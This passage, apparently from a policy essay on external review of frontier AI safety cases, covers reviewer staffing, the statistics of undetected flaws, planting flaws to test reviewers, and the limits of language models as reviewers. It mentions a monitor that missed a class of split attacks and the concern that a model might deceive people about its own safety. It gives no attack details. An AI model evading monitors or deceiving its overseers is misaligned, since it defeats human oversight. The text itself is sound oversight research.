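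The public version contains the final claim, the main objections, the developer's answers and the panel's reasons. It includes the finding that the first monitor missed a whole class of attacks, but leaves out how to carry them out. The lead reviewer confirms that this summary is fair, a step Brundage and colleagues also propose. The company's board receives the full report.

The approval lasts only while its assumptions hold. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* lists several reasons to reopen a case, including an update to the model, a jump in its capabilities, a new use and new information about threats. In this example, replacing the monitor would be another reason. Developers update models too often for every change to restart the review, and Brundage and colleagues note that nobody has agreed how large a change should be to require one. The panel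 could require the developer to rerun the 50 split attacks after every update and reopen the case if the monitor catches fewer than 46.

### How many reviewers would it take?

One round of review took the outsiders who examined Google DeepMind's argument about 4 person-months. If a developer produced three safety cases in each of four release cycles a year, and each case needed two rounds, the work would come to

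$$4 \times 2 \times 3 \times 4 = 96 \text{ person-months a year}$$

which is enough to occupy 8 people full-time. The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Person-months a year | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 8 |
| One round for each case | 48 | 4 |
| After the first cycle, reviewers examine only what changed, with a third of the work | 48 | 4 |
| Two teams for every case | 192 | 16 |
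| A release cycle every month | 288 | 24 |
| 24 person-months for each case, as much as Apollo's assessment at OpenAI | 288 | 24 |

The figure of 4 person-months is more likely too low than too high, because the reviewers ran no tests on the model and interviewed nobody. It could be too high because they spent part of that time reconstructing information that a cooperative developer would have supplied. The table also leaves out the panel, the developer's own staff, and the reviewers' holidays and training. If reviewers spent 80% of their time on reviews, the estimate would rise from 8 people per developer to 10, or 50 for five developers.

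Fifty people would be a small expense for the industry, but few people have the right skills. A team with access to the company's systems would need several kinds:

| Skill | Use in the review | Where such people often work |
|---|---|---|
| Safety engineering | Finding hazards and gaps in the argument | Nuclear, rail and aviation companies, their regulators, consultancies |
| Training and testing AI models | Judging whether the tests could reveal the danger | AI developers, evaluators such as METR and Apollo, government institutes, universities |
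| Computer security | Attacking monitors and access controls | Security-testing firms, technology companies, governments |
| Knowledge of a particular danger, such as biological weapons | Judging whether a test resembles the real task | University and government laboratories, specialist nonprofits |
| Statistics | Checking samples, surveys and repeated tests | Universities, drug companies and their regulators |
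| Running a fair hearing | Managing deadlines, evidence and disputes | Courts, law firms, regulators |

The second group is the hardest to recruit from. Brundage and colleagues note that many frontier AI experts own shares in frontier AI companies. They would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company under review, but let other experts who own shares contribute if they disclose them. People who recently left the company could work on a narrow technical question under someone else's direction.

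Experience of reviewing safety cases is also rare. Feakins and colleagues listed the main research on alignment safety cases in March 2026 and found that none of it had gone through formal peer review. Academics could help, and Brundage and colleagues want to train graduate students and professors who already have many of the technical skills. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* suggests that a new team practise on a small safety case that another team has already reviewed, and then compare results.

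### What does a reviewer's silence prove?

A reviewer may report no serious objection because the safety case is sound or because they missed a serious flaw. Their report is more reassuring if they usually find such flaws.

Suppose a safety case has a 20% chance of having a fatal flaw, meaning one that would change the decision if people knew about it, and that the reviewer finds half of these flaws and never raises a false alarm. Out of 100 safety cases, 20 have a fatal flaw, and the reviewer finds 10 of them. The reviewer finds nothing in the other 10 or in the 80 sound cases. So when the reviewer finds nothing, the chance that the case has a fatal flaw is 10 out of 90, or about 11%.

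A second, fully independent reviewer would find half of the 10 flaws that the first one missed. Neither reviewer would object to the other 5 flawed cases or the 80 sound ones, which leaves a risk of 5 out of 85, or about 6%. If the second reviewer missed exactly the same flaws as the first, the risk would stay at 11%. Most pairs of reviewers would fall in between. For example, if the second one found a fifth of those 10 flaws, the risk would fall to 8 out of 88, or about 9%.

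Real reviewers also raise false alarms. Let *p* be the chance of a fatal flaw before the review, *d* the chance that the reviewer detects a flaw that is there, and *f* the chance that the reviewer claims to find a fatal flaw in a sound case. The chance of a flaw after silence is then

$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

In the same example, 20% of safety cases are flawed and the reviewer objects to half of those. If the reviewer also objects to a quarter of sound cases, the chance that a case is flawed falls only to about 14% when the reviewer raises no objection. If the reviewer objects to half of sound cases, the chance stays at 20%, and the lack of an objection is no evidence that the case is sound.

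False alarms also make objections weaker evidence of a flaw. If the reviewer raised false alarms in a quarter of sound cases, it would object to 10 flawed cases and 20 sound ones out of every 100, so two out of three objections would be wrong. An objection would still be useful, because it would raise the chance of a flaw from 20% to 33%. But since most objections would be wrong, somebody has to hear the developer's answer before stopping a release.

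### Planting flaws

Nobody knows what share of fatal flaws AI safety reviewers find. The people running a review could measure this by working with the developer to plant fatal flaws in a copy of the safety case and counting how many the reviewers find.

The planted flaws should resemble mistakes that reviewers have found in real safety cases. One copy might count nine versions of the same test as nine separate tests. Another might report a missing survey answer as a "no", and a third might leave out the premise that a monitor reads changes one at a time. Missing premises are the most important kind to plant, because a careful proofreader who could find a wrong number might never notice them.

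The reviewers would know that some of their cases contained planted flaws, but not which ones. A sealed list would record each flaw, and the panel would open it before any decision, so that nobody approved or rejected a doctored case by mistake.

A few planted flaws would give only a rough estimate of reviewers' detection rate. If reviewers found 10 out of 20, the best estimate would be 50%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 27% to 73%. In the example with a 20% prior risk and no false alarms, the risk after reviewers reported no flaws would then be between 6% and 15%. A developer that planted two flaws in each of its 12 safety cases a year would need most of a year to plant 20, so evaluators would learn faster by pooling their results.

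Planted flaws are also probably easier to find than real ones, because somebody had to think of them first. A high score would therefore be weak evidence that the reviewers could find a flaw that nobody had imagined, though a low score would be strong evidence that they needed help. False alarms are harder to measure, because nobody can supply a safety case that is certain to be sound. The closest substitute is to count how many of a reviewer's objections the panel rejects after hearing both sides.

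Two teams working separately can provide another estimate of how many flaws remain unfound, by a method biologists use to count fish. Suppose one team finds 12 genuine flaws and the other finds 10, with 6 in common. The second team found half of the flaws the first team found, so it probably found about half of all the flaws, which suggests a total of about 20. Together the teams found 16, which leaves about 4 unfound. The true number is higher if the teams share blind spots, because both will miss the same flaws.

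### Can language models find the flaws?

*CoDefeater* (Gohar and Lutz, 2024) tested whether GPT-3.5 could find defeaters that human experts had already written down. The test used part of a safety case for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams, and a smaller case about whether a drone's battery would last for its mission. Together the cases had 123 defeaters. The model saw one claim at a time, with no information about the rest of the system.

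In both cases, it fully matched more than half of the experts' defeaters and partly matched more than a third. It missed 17 altogether. For the drone, it also produced five reasonable defeaters that the experts had overlooked. One was that the drone might use extra power to dodge birds, which do attack drones.

The defeaters the model missed were often doubts about a claim's assumptions. One claim described how the collider's protection system would respond to the loss of a particular 10 MHz signal. A human analyst had asked whether that was the right signal to monitor, but the model's output did not include this question. In the footbridge example, a reviewer with this weakness might list many ways a weld could fail but never ask whether the deck would sway.

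GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so these results are a poor guide to what current models would miss. They also show little about false alarms. Gohar and Lutz report that some suggestions were redundant or far-fetched, such as defeaters about budget constraints. If a newer model produced 300 objections to a safety case, a person who needed 20 minutes to assess each one would spend 100 hours on them.

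The larger problem is that different models make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, whereas for human forecasters it is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. If *n* equally accurate forecasters have errors with a correlation of *r*, averaging their forecasts is worth as much as averaging those of

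$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

fully independent forecasters. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent ones, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1. Forecasting is a different task from finding flaws in an argument, so the figures may not carry over, but they are a reason to doubt that three models' silence means much more than one's.

A stronger model may find more flaws in a safety case than a weaker one, but the model that helped write the case may also miss most of the flaws that remain. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models made more similar errors, as did models with the same developer or base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes became more similar as their capabilities improved.

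A developer's own model is a poor choice to review that developer's safety case, especially when the question is whether the model is deceiving people. Clymer and colleagues expect that AI systems may eventually become so complex that people have to rely on AI advisers to judge their safety. But they would first require good evidence that the adviser is trustworthy, and the adviser can't supply that evidence about itself.

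Models could still help human reviewers. The reviewers would write their sealed opinions first, so that the models' suggestions did not limit their thinking, and then use models from several other developers to look for flaws they had missed. A model's detection rate would also be easier to measure than a person's, because a model can review hundreds of safety cases with planted flaws in a day. With 400 planted flaws, the margin of error around a 50% detection rate would be about 5 percentage points. The planted flaws would have to stay secret, or later models might learn them in training.

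### Delay, secrecy and obstruction

Developers can reasonably object that a review would delay their products. The part-time reviewers of Google DeepMind's case took three months, but six people working full-time could do the same work in about three weeks. Two rounds would then take about six weeks, plus the time the developer needs to respond. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* leaves open whether a faster cycle would work, and some steps depend on new experiments that extra reviewers can't speed up.

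Six weeks is a long time for a company that releases a model every three months, but much of the review could take place earlier. Brundage and colleagues would examine slow-changing matters such as governance once or twice a year and use automated monitoring for whatever changes fastest. The review before release would then mainly cover what was new about the model. One reason to employ more than the eight reviewers in the original estimate is that eight would have no spare time, so a late answer from the developer in one cycle would delay the next.

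Developers have good reason to control who reads secret evidence, but a few trusted reviewers can examine it on site, so secrecy is a weak reason to have no review. Sharing reviewers between companies would save scarce expertise but increase the risk that one company's secrets reach another. For the most sensitive material, it may be worth paying for reviewers who review only one developer at a time.

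Challengers could also use the procedure to obstruct a release they oppose for other reasons. One remedy, based on the rules for reactor contentions, is to require challengers to identify the disputed step in each objection, give a reason and explain why the dispute matters to the decision. Reviewers could also have to state what evidence would satisfy them. After the second round, the panel would accept new objections only if they relied on new evidence.

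These rules should be easier to meet than those for reactors, because AI reviewers, unlike intervenors, would have access to internal evidence before writing their objections.

A developer can obstruct a review too, by answering late or refusing access. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference if a company withholds evidence without good reason, assuming that it would have counted against the company. A deadline also needs a rule for what happens when it passes, because the developer could win by stalling if the release then went ahead automatically, as could the challengers if it stayed blocked. The panel could instead rule against whichever side caused the delay.
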